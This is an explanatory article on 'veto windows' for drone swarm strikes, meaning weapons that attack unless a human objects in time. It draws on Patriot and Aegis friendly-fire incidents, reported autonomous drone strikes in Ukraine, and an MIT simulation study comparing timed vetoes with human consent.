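# Veto windows for drone swarm strikes: when a swarm fires unless a human objects in time

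## What is a veto window, and why would a military want one?

A veto window is a short period in which a person can stop a weapon from attacking a target that its software has chosen. The weapon notifies the person of the planned strike and attacks unless they object in time. A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide up a task under one operator. A veto window lets that operator supervise many strikes without ordering any of them. Researchers who study how people work with machines call this management by exception, in which the machine acts unless a human stops it. The usual alternative is management by consent, in which the machine proposes an action and waits for a human to approve it.

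### One engagement from start to finish

An engagement is the use of a weapon against one selected target. Suppose a drone is circling above a road. Its camera picks up a shape that recognition software labels a military truck (detection). The software then checks the truck against rules that people loaded before launch, such as the kinds of target allowed, the area and the hour when permission ends, and assigns a drone to attack it (target selection). The operator's screen shows the target, its location and the time remaining (announcement), and the countdown starts. The drone attacks when the countdown ends unless the operator presses the veto first.

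The window runs from the announcement to the last moment at which a veto can still stop the engagement. It closes some time before impact because the veto has to travel back over the radio and leave the drone room to turn away.

One published design comes close to this sequence, though only in simulation. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had one operator supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences. In the most automated version, the computer armed the weapons and fired them itself once the aircraft was at its assigned target, already armed and inside its time slot. Up to 30 seconds before each arming and each firing, a coloured box appeared beside that aircraft's timeline, yellow for arming and red for firing. The operator could use either box to veto the action, so there were two chances to stop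 each attack. The operator's decision was easier than it would be with a swarm that finds its own targets, because people had drawn up the target list in advance. A wrong attack was typically one on a target that commanders had since removed from the list, and the operator learned of the removal through a chat box. With a swarm that finds its own targets, the operator has to judge whether the thing in the picture is a target at all.

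### Consent, exception and the ten levels

The distinction between consent and exception goes back to a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater machines. The computer takes over more of the work at each level. The right-hand column below follows from the definitions and is not part of the original scale.

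| Level | What the computer does | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and acts | No action |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | No action |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few | No action |
| 4 | Recommends one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the human approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | Action |
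| 7 | Acts, then always tells the human | Action |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the human only on request | Action |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the human only if it selects to | Action |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human | Action |

Cummings and Mitchell put management by consent, where the system acts only if a human approves, at level 5 on the automation scale. Management by exception, where the system acts unless a human objects in time, is level 6.

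Military writers more often speak of loops. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* defines a system with a human "in the loop" as one that applies force only with human authorisation. A system with a human "on the loop" applies force without authorisation while a person supervises and can override it. Level 5 is in the loop and level 6 is on it. But "on the loop" is a broader category than a veto window, and so is the matching US category, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. An operator who watches a map and holds a single abort button is also on the loop, even with no notice of individual attacks, whereas a veto window gives notice of every attack before it happens.

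When a weapon needs an operator's consent to fire, silence blocks the attack, whether the operator is unsure, busy with another target, or dead, or the radio has failed. Under a timed veto, the attack goes ahead in all of those cases. The drone cannot distinguish an operator who studied the picture and agreed from one who never saw it, because neither sends a signal. The record will not show the difference afterwards either, unless the designers also log which announcements the operator opened and for how long.

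In a hypothetical example, with illustrative figures that describe no real system, a swarm announces 20 engagements at once, the window is 30 seconds, and one operator needs 10 seconds to review each announcement. The operator can review three before time runs out. If the scheme requires consent, at most three attacks go ahead in those 30 seconds and the other 17 wait; reviewing all 20 takes 200 seconds. If the scheme is a veto window, at least 17 attacks go ahead without any human having reviewed them. The operator's review speed is the same in both cases, but it limits the number of attacks only when the scheme requires consent.

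### Why a swarm's announcements arrive together

Twenty simultaneous announcements are close to how a swarm is meant to work, although that depends on what one means by a swarm, and people use the word loosely. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls it one of the most overused words of the war in Ukraine, where people routinely apply it to large Russian attacks with Shahed drones. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes current technology as a single operator running multiple platforms, and distinguishes this from groups of "collectively intelligent" drones that react to new situations by themselves. Even well-known cases are hard to classify. RUSI calls Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's strike on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, swarm-like because of its autopilot and machine-vision software, but the Lieber Institute's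 *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) cites reports that a separate pilot flew each drone.

Coordination between drones matters for a veto scheme because it can make the countdowns coincide. The Ukrainian company Swarmer says that drones running its software decide the order of attack among themselves and adjust when, for example, one battery runs low (Cherevko, 2025, *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*). Drones that coordinate like this tend to reach an area together, and one sighting of a convoy can put several targets on the shared map at once. Commanders also want the drones to strike together because, as RUSI notes, an attack by dozens of drones at once could use up much of a defender's stock of interceptors. Staggering the attacks would spread out the countdowns and help the operator, but it would remove much of the reason for using a swarm.

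The announcements also share sources of error. The Lieber Institute describes three designs for turning many drones' readings into one action. A small group may attack only when every member's own reading passes its threshold for a target. A large group may accept that many drones will fail, as long as enough get through. Or one lead drone may coordinate the rest, so an enemy who deceives the leader deceives them all. The institute adds that an adversary could slowly corrupt the drones' shared picture while the swarm's internal records still looked orderly.

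Because the drones in a swarm share a map, 20 announcements from one swarm are not independent. If the map labels farm tractors as armoured vehicles, every drone will announce its tractor with the same confidence, and the operator may well take the agreement for confirmation. An interviewer asked Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, whether one drone's mistake could set off a chain of wrong decisions. He agreed that mistakes are possible, Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports, and said that the company tests to lower the error rate and to trace each error to its cause.

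### The case for a veto window, and the case against

Supporters' first argument is speed. According to The Cipher Brief, attack drones that cost as little as $400, together with software that identifies targets, have cut the time between spotting a target and striking it from days to minutes. The time pressure is even greater in defence. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy an incoming drone without a human approving each interception, and The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. This is a limited argument for veto windows, because an interceptor that must fire within fractions of a second leaves no time for a veto either. A veto window suits engagements that are slow enough for a countdown but too numerous for one person to approve one by one.

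Operators are scarce, too. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukraine is building autonomy into its drones and ground robots because it lacks people, so that one operator can run several machines. The Cipher Brief puts Ukrainian front-line units at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength and mentions a brigade that reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week. Software has already increased the number of machines one person can control. RUSI cites a 2007 study that put the limit at five vehicles, and says one person can now control 100 drones.

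Software can and does take over the steering of 100 drones, but a veto window does not shorten the 10 seconds a person needs to decide whether a picture shows a soldier or a farmer. Apart from the occasional button press, it saves labour only when the person skips the review. A military that adopts a veto window to save on operators is therefore relying on unchecked engagements being good enough. That may be reasonable for some targets, such as incoming drones over open country, but the military still has to justify it with more than the existence of a veto button.

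The third argument for a timed veto is that an attack can proceed even if the radio link fails. RUSI notes that the high-definition video links on which tactical drones depend can degrade suddenly after a few kilometres, although newer equipment reaches 10 kilometres and more, and jamming can cut a link at any range. If a strike requires the operator's consent, losing the link stops it, whereas under a timed veto it goes ahead. However, the operator also needs the link to veto a strike, so once it fails, the weapon has moved from level 6 to somewhere near level 10 without anyone deciding that it should. Designers could prevent this by having the drone hold fire unless the operator's station confirms that the announcement arrived, but then jamming would stop the attack again and most of the advantage would disappear.

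Critics worry most that people will approve targets as a formality, without really considering them. The Cipher Brief gives the example of Avengers, a Ukrainian system that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or one every 50 seconds around the clock. People still validate those targets, but The Cipher Brief asks when exhausted staff begin to "rubber-stamp" results that they cannot re-examine. Cummings and Mitchell discuss the timed veto specifically. They write that management by exception may not be feasible when a mistaken action is as serious as wrongly releasing a weapon.

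A defender of the veto window can fairly point out that Avengers requires consent, and that an overloaded person can click "yes" as thoughtlessly as they can fail to object. But thoughtless inaction is worse than thoughtless approval. Approval takes at least one human act per attack, which limits how fast unconsidered attacks can happen. Inaction sets no such limit, so the same inattention that lets a swarm of 20 attack would also let a swarm of 200 attack.

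### What a successful veto takes

How much protection the window gives depends on its catch rate, the share of wrong engagements that the operator vetoes in time. To catch a wrong engagement the operator has to review it, recognise that it is wrong, and get the veto to the drone before the window closes. Hence:

catch rate = (chance of review) × (chance of recognition, once reviewed) × (chance that the veto arrives in time, once recognised)

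This is arithmetic, not a research finding. Each chance applies only if the previous step has succeeded, so the chances can be multiplied even if the steps influence one another.

In the scenario of 20 announcements, the operator reviews three. If the announcements come up in random order, a wrong engagement has a 3 in 20 chance of being reviewed, or 0.15. If the operator recognises 80 per cent of the wrong engagements they review, and 90 per cent of the resulting vetoes arrive in time, the catch rate is 0.15 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.108, so about 11 per cent of wrong engagements are stopped. Sharper images that raised recognition to 95 per cent would raise the catch rate only to about 13 per cent. Even with perfect recognition and a perfect radio, it could not exceed 15 per cent, because the operator would still review only three of the 20 announcements.

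The factors also trade off against each other. An operator who spends five seconds on each announcement can review six of them, but will probably recognise fewer of the bad ones. Taking longer over each makes the bad ones easier to recognise, but the operator reviews fewer and has less time left to veto.

### Where things stand in 2026

As of early December 2026, no drone swarm, fielded or tested, is publicly known to use a timed veto. Armed forces do not publish their control software, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that none exists. Most swarms described in public accounts need a human decision before they attack, but in a few cases drones have attacked with no human control after launch.

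A live-fire test at Camp Blanding in Florida belongs with the first group. Defense and Munitions carries an account from Auterion, whose software ran the test, in which one operator commanded three strike drones against three targets at the same time. The software handled navigation, formation and final guidance, while the operator assigned the objectives and authorised lethal force, a form of consent that is easy to manage with three drones. Swarmer's missions are also small. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* cites a Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the system more than 100 times in a year, mostly with three drones and sometimes with as many as eight, though tests had reached 25. A human sets the target and the drones arrange the rest. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), from November, describes group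 control already used to carry cargo at the front, with the operator taking manual control of a drone in the final minutes.

Sources disagree on whether any of this amounts to swarm warfare. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, state that Ukraine already uses swarm systems. RUSI says that swarms have not been used on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. BAE Systems' *Stop operating drones. Start commanding swarms* (2026) says they are a long way from real deployment, even though a manufacturer has reason to be optimistic, and lists the burden of decisions on the operator among the open problems. Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as a swarm. At least one unit regularly uses groups of three drones that settle their own order of attack, but no one has shown that dozens of drones that find and share out targets among themselves are in regular use.

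The best-known case of a strike without human approval comes from near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. New Scientist first reported it on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said that in a test around mid-2024, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in what he called "Terminator mode", set to attack whatever they found in a given area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports his statement that the drones had no connection to anyone and sent back no video. Drones with human pilots later flew over and found, in his words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

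This is level 10 on the ten-level scale. People chose the area and the launch time, and after that nobody could see a target, let alone veto an attack on it. The evidence is thin because it comes from one man with a commercial interest in the technology, and the deaths are inferred from the later flights. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and that Ukraine's official position rules out weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement.

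The evidence is firmer for a Russian attack in July 2026, though it involved a single drone. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a drone that its operators had programmed to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It failed to clear a building, exploded near people sheltering and killed three civilians. Forensic analysis found that it had been flying without any link to an operator, so here too a veto could not have reached it.

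Press reports describe the Bakhmut test as a one-off, and Ukraine's rules still forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. But Tom's Hardware reports that officials at the press event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Kokhanovskyy wants the rules to change and is now building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, which will need a human only at the last step, according to a separate article in Small Wars Journal. If that step means approving each interception, one person could have to make dozens of approvals within seconds during a mass attack, and the temptation to treat silence as approval will be strong.

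## What do air and missile defence systems show about human vetoes?

Since the Cold War, armed forces have had weapons that fire unless a person stops them, mostly for shooting down missiles and aircraft. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites the US Army's Patriot missile system and the US Navy's Aegis combat system and Phalanx gun to show that autonomy in weapons is not new. The record of these systems is the closest thing to field evidence on the timed veto.

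### What the operator can stop, and when

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station with a crew of three, and several missile launchers. The computer follows each object in the sky as a "track" and classifies it by its speed, its flight path and its reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats and a person must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator halts the engagement. The operator can also abort the interceptor in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

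Aegis does a similar job on warships. Its crew switches on stored rules, called doctrines, one at a time or together. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) find close matches between these doctrines and Patriot's modes. Some doctrines only identify tracks or clear false ones from the screen. "Auto SM" picks out threats for the crew to engage by hand, while "Auto-Special" fires by itself at anything that meets the set criteria.

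| Mode | If the operator does nothing | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | No shot | Authorise the shot; abort the missile in flight |
| Patriot, automatic | Shot | Halt the engagement; abort the missile in flight |
| Aegis, Auto SM | No shot | Engage by hand |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | Shot | Halt the engagement |
| Phalanx, automatic | Shot | Order the gun to hold fire, if there is time |

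Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship from missiles that have got past the ship's other defences. A missile flying at, say, 300 metres a second covers the last three kilometres in ten seconds. The operator in the scenario of 20 announcements needs that long to review just one. In practice, a human makes the decision about Phalanx earlier, when switching it to automatic.

On the ten-level scale, Patriot's semi-automatic mode is level 5 and its automatic mode is level 6. The automatic mode has no fixed countdown, so the time an operator has to veto depends on how soon the incoming object will arrive. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, since crews have few chances to influence an engagement once it has begun.

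He traces this to the mode's origin in Safeguard, a 1970s system that engineers had built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space and later adapted for Patriot. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly jets and other air traffic, and when the Army first fielded it, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. In Hawley's account, the Army came out of the war with far too much faith in the automatic mode.

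### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. As the Tornado began to descend, the crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

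The inquiry found many contributing faults. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because of a power loss that the cockpit did not show. The battery had not loaded a simpler IFF code, used by all coalition aircraft, that could have provided a second check. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring unit and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

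This crew had twice the 30 seconds allowed in the swarm scenario and only one track to judge. They reviewed it, but all their information supported the same conclusion, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting might have saved the Tornado, since the inquiry judged that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft once its flight path changed. Extra seconds can help even if the operator does not think any harder, because the sensors can collect new data.

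Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt.

By then commanders had added a safeguard. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, they could produce false missile tracks, called "ghost tracks". The officer in charge at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

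Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the missile's expected position, it switched on its own seeker and detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to his aircraft carrier, was the third airman to die.

The standby rule had in effect turned automatic mode into management by consent. A single order undid this because the person who gave it had forgotten, or never knew, what the computer would do next. The second report was little help because, although the two batteries appeared to confirm each other, interference between radars probably caused the error. Drones that share a map can similarly all mislabel the same tractors.

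The officer had one more chance to stop the missile after launch. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting it. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight and maintains that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on the official investigation, states that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. The public summary did not specify which ones, so it is hard to tell how far the two accounts conflict.

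### Training, trust and the shortage of real targets

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection. Patriot engaged all nine, and none caused damage or deaths. Including the two friendly aircraft, Patriot engaged 11 targets, and two of them (18 per cent) were mistakes. This figure leaves out any wrong engagements that crews stopped, so it doesn't show how often crews catch mistakes.

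The nine enemy missiles came amid some 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for each missile. With about 60 Patriot units watching, the board estimated there could have been millions of sightings of friendly aircraft. If one sighting in a million led to a mistaken shot, two million sightings would produce two. A classifier can therefore be right almost every time and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it classifies a target as hostile.

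The board concluded that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust its software, suited a heavy missile attack but not the war in which Patriot was being used. It recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to make that possible.

Hawley, who led the Army's study of the problem, agrees with the board about trust but doubts that people can do the job it wanted to give them. The general who requested the study described that job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites research showing that even motivated people struggle to watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. Training made the problem worse, because it rewarded crews for completing drills by rote and seldom made them question a classification.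 Hawley concludes that a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic.

Taking the decision away from the crews also had a drawback. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, and Hawley writes that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the effect of the delay was never tested.

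The Army later taught trainees to question the system's classifications, and soldiers seem to have learned this. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators. They asked each to rank eight problems by how much they could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. Not fully understanding how the system works ranked as the most harmful, with an average of 6.9. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, ranked as the second least harmful, at 3.0. Most of the soldiers said that training had stressed the dangers of automation bias so heavily that they would not simply go along with the computer.

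That is some evidence that the Army's culture has changed, but weak evidence about how soldiers behave. People who accept a machine's answer too readily are unlikely to notice that they do, and the warrant officers who specialise in the system rated the danger higher than other soldiers did. The more experienced interviewees also recognised that operators rely more on automation as their attention fades. Deployed Patriot operators typically work 12 to 24 hours at a stretch. Hawley reported in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

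The ranking and the shootdowns are more consistent than they first appear. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready could have made that mistake simply by misunderstanding the computer's mode, without being in awe of the computer. Drzymala and colleagues likewise argue that automation bias can come from ignorance of the system, which suggests that telling operators to be sceptical will achieve little unless they also know what to doubt.

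### When people decide and still get it wrong

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 appeared on its radar. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. They made the decision to fire themselves, about four minutes after the plane appeared. The Navy, unlike the Army with Patriot, trained its crews to put human judgement ahead of the computer's.

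Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. *Machine Failing* gives several possible reasons. The display had no indicator for the rate of climb, although an engineer had fought to include one, so operators had to calculate it from altitudes taken at different times, in their heads or on a scratch pad. The computer may also have given the airliner a new track number without alerting anyone, and reassigned the old number to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have been told that the aircraft was descending. Or someone may have misread the falling distance as falling altitude.

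Investigators at the time blamed stress and the crew's tendency to see what they expected. Later studies put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. On either account, neither more human involvement nor a window eight times as long as the one in the swarm scenario protected the passengers. The operators looked at the right aircraft and had time to stop, so in the catch-rate formula the failure was in recognition.

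The case is evidence against assuming that a weapon becomes safer each time a person takes over one of its decisions. It does not show that Aegis should have been left to decide alone. In automatic mode, Aegis would have fired or held fire according to criteria that people had set beforehand, and nobody can tell from the altitude data alone which it would have done.

The problem was not limited to 1980s displays. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that the ship's crew had mistaken for a Houthi cruise missile, and narrowly missed a second jet. Both airmen in the first jet ejected and survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was faulty and that the sailors on watch did not know. The Navy's investigation held the captain responsible for the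 decision to shoot. It also found that crew members ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, so attempts to veto the engagement failed.

### Does the record carry over to a swarm that attacks?

There is a reasonable argument that experience with air and missile defence supports using vetoes for drone swarms. Armed forces have used automatic engagement for decades, and it worked against ballistic missiles in 2003. The operator of a drone circling over a road could have more time than a Patriot crew facing an incoming missile, and could see a picture of the target instead of a symbol. ARI's list also includes offensive weapons such as Harpy-type drones, which loiter over an area and dive on enemy radars. On this argument, if a veto is acceptable when there is only a minute to use it, it should be more acceptable when there is time to think.

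Air and missile defences use a veto because there is too little time to ask for consent. A Patriot crew may be killed while waiting for approval. An attacker, however, usually chooses when to strike, and if there is time for a careful veto, there is generally time to ask for consent. Delay matters more when a target is fleeting, such as a rocket launcher about to fire or drive off. That is a reason for a timed veto against those particular targets, but not against every truck on a road.

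The targets also differ. Once a crew knows that an object is a ballistic missile heading for a city, it has little left to decide, because nobody is aboard and the missile cannot surrender. An operator who has correctly identified a person or a truck still has much more to decide. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but not in close combat on the ground.

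Ramos's own experience also shows the limits of human judgement. In Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised fire on a position after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team had all indicated that the enemy was there. It was the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. He accepts that software that flags contradictions might have helped, but he objects to letting it make the decision.

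A missile defence crew also knows roughly what to look for. A ballistic missile follows a distinctive path, and most military aircraft carry a transponder that can identify them as friendly. Even so, Patriot misidentified a descending jet as a missile. A swarm searching open country must pick targets from everything that moves there, including civilian vehicles such as tractors, which don't carry transponders. The imbalance that led to Patriot's error, thousands of harmless objects for each real target, could easily be worse on the ground, with fewer ways to check each object.

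Patriot and Phalanx protect a particular place or ship, so their crews can learn the local traffic and planners can route friendly aircraft around them, as the Defense Science Board recommended after 2003. Both are much harder with a swarm roaming over a wide area. US policy makes a similar distinction by exempting some local defence from its special review of autonomous weapons.

In one respect, though, an operator supervising an attack has an easier job. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was about to hit them, so they thought hesitating would probably get them killed. Someone supervising a strike from a safe distance usually risks only a missed target, and so can veto whenever in doubt. That advantage disappears when the operator has no time to review an announced strike.

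The precedent is strongest for swarms that do the same job as Patriot, such as interceptor drones guarding a base against incoming drones, as long as friendly aircraft stay out of the area. For a swarm hunting vehicles or people, the better model is Patriot's semi-automatic mode, in which a person authorises each attack and can still call it off while the weapon is in flight.

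## What have experiments on timed vetoes and consent found?

If approving each attack is safer than vetoing the bad ones, people should let through fewer wrong strikes when a weapon needs their approval than when it fires unless they object in time. Combat records can't show whether this is true, because nobody counted the mistakes that Patriot and Aegis crews stopped. In an experiment, researchers plant the mistakes themselves, so they know how many there were.

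A team at MIT ran an experiment of this kind for Boeing, the one with the yellow and red veto boxes. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes it in full. Cummings and Mitchell later wrote a shorter and more cautious article about it.

### Four drones, 12 people and a veto box

Twelve people took part, with an average age of 26. Nine were US Air Force officers or officer trainees, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated a military drone. After up to two hours of training, each participant supervised four simulated drones on two half-hour missions, with 19 targets per mission. In the quieter mission, seven unexpected events forced a change of plan, such as a new target, a new enemy position or a broken drone. The busier mission had 13 such events, some less than a minute apart. Participants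 also had to answer questions that commanders typed into a chat box.

Three people used each of four versions of the software.

| Version | Level on the ten-level scale | What the computer provided | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | A table of targets and times | The operator |
| Passive | 2 | The same information as a coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active | 4 | The timeline, warnings of busy periods and suggestions for delaying targets | The operator |
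| Super-active (timed veto) | 6 | The timeline, and veto boxes with a countdown of up to 30 seconds | The computer, unless the operator vetoed |

No version used level 5, which is consent in the strict sense, because the researchers thought it too similar to the versions they did test. That judgment is surprising for a weapon, since silence stops an attack at level 5 but not at level 6. The experiment is still useful because in three of the four versions nothing fired without an order. The passive and timed-veto versions give the cleanest comparison, since operators saw the same timeline and the main difference was what happened if they did nothing.

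Wrong strikes were attacks on targets that commanders had withdrawn during the mission. Commanders announced each withdrawal with a red message and a warning sound. Participants made one wrong strike in the quieter missions and seven in the busier ones. Each person nominally faced two withdrawn targets in the quieter mission and three in the busier one, so the nominal rates were one in 24 (4 per cent) and seven in 36 (19 per cent). The actual number of chances differed somewhat, because operators could not mistakenly destroy a target their drone never reached. The effect of workload was statistically significant. If workload made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in 100.

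The effect of the software was far from statistically significant. The manual group made the most wrong strikes, the veto group came second, and the passive and active groups tied for the fewest. There were only seven wrong strikes in all, and the manual group made the most, so the veto group can hardly have made more than three. A few lapses by one person could explain why it did worse than the passive and active groups. The experiment was also far too small to answer the question. By a standard calculation, a researcher would need about 200 withdrawn targets per group to reliably detect a rise in wrong strikes from 10 to 20 per cent, and each group had about nine in the busier mission.

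Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim in the summary of the 2005 report, where they write that the timed veto led to more "catastrophic events" in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. In the body of the report, these are the withdrawn targets, and the manual group destroyed more of them. Cummings and Mitchell later wrote in an article that the difference was not significant and that automation bias "may" explain it, although they still list evidence of automation bias among the findings in the abstract.

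The simulated drones flew about four times faster than real ones would, to fit a strike that normally takes hours into 30 minutes. Events therefore crowded together more than in a real strike, though Mitchell and colleagues argue that this made up for the simplified task. Even so, announcements were less frequent than a swarm's would be. Each of the 19 targets had an arming box and a firing box, which makes 38 announcements in 30 minutes, or one every 47 seconds on average. The operators who missed withdrawn targets were busy, but mostly with changing routes and answering questions, and no operator had to face 20 countdowns at once.

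### High scores and unused veto boxes

The veto group had the best overall performance score, although in the busier mission only its lead over the active group was statistically significant. Observers also rated it highest for understanding the current situation, though not for foreseeing what would happen next. Given that understanding, it seems odd that the veto group made more wrong strikes than two of the other groups.

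Part of the explanation may be the way the researchers measured understanding. They averaged two ratings, one for how often an operator let a drone fly on under enemy fire and one for how long drones sat at their targets because the operator had lost track of them. In the veto group the computer did the firing, so a drone seldom had reason to sit at a target. The group would have done well on that half of the measure even if its members had paid no more attention than anyone else. (The later article attributes the scores to questions in the chat box, but according to the 2005 report, the researchers discarded those answers because they did not match the observers' ratings.)

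Operators in the veto group correctly cancelled an arming or firing 13 times. They used the veto box, the safeguard under test, for only five of these. In the other eight cases they deleted the target from the drone's route, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that the operators understood the problem and were not clicking boxes by reflex.

The researchers suspect that operators saw routes as their own job and firing as the computer's, and so hesitated to interfere with it. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulation by Calhoun and others that fits this idea. People did better at two linked tasks, assigning sensors to drones and planning the drones' routes, when both had the same level of automation. The MIT software left routing to the human and gave firing to the computer, which may have encouraged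 operators to stop watching the firing.

The timed veto also freed little attention. The veto group answered the commanders' questions about as slowly as the manual group, and more slowly than the passive and active groups, even though the computer did all the arming and firing. Mitchell and colleagues think that people who no longer carry out a task have to work harder to keep track of it.

Members of the manual group ordered every attack themselves yet made the most wrong strikes, which is a reason not to trust human control too much. They kept the work manageable by scanning the screens in a fixed pattern, as pilots learn to do, but the pattern became so automatic that they sometimes fired on a withdrawn target along with the rest. Workload may also have contributed, since the order to cancel usually came shortly before the strike was due.

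### Most of the delay came from not noticing

Mitchell and colleagues also timed how long drones waited for human attention and sorted the waits by cause. Sometimes the operator was already dealing with the drone and needed time to finish. Sometimes the operator was busy with another drone and turned to the waiting one as soon as possible. Sometimes the operator had not noticed that the drone needed anything, which the researchers attribute to a loss of situation awareness, the understanding of what is going on and what is likely to happen next.

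Operators' failure to notice waiting drones accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting time in the quieter missions and 72 per cent in the busier ones. The share spent waiting in line behind another drone rose from 5 to 11 per cent, and the time operators spent dealing with drones made up the rest. These proportions did not differ significantly between the four versions of the software. Operators whose drones waited unnoticed for longer scored much lower on performance, with a correlation of −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Some of that correlation is built in, because a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of waiting time.

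Failing to notice that a drone needs attention is the most dangerous kind of delay in a veto window, because the countdown continues regardless. In the scenario of 20 simultaneous announcements, the operator can review three in 30 seconds only by starting each review the moment the last one ends. The MIT participants often took far longer than that to realise that a drone needed them, so three is the most an operator could review. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue more generally that predictions of how many drones one person can control have to include the waiting that people cause.

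Mitchell and colleagues conclude that no amount of autonomy will remove the limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise, because someone still has to keep track of what they are all doing. That is plausible for someone who must judge each attack. But an experiment with four drones and 12 participants can't show where the limit lies, and the researchers expected more training and a better display to reduce the share of time lost because participants didn't notice what the drones were doing.

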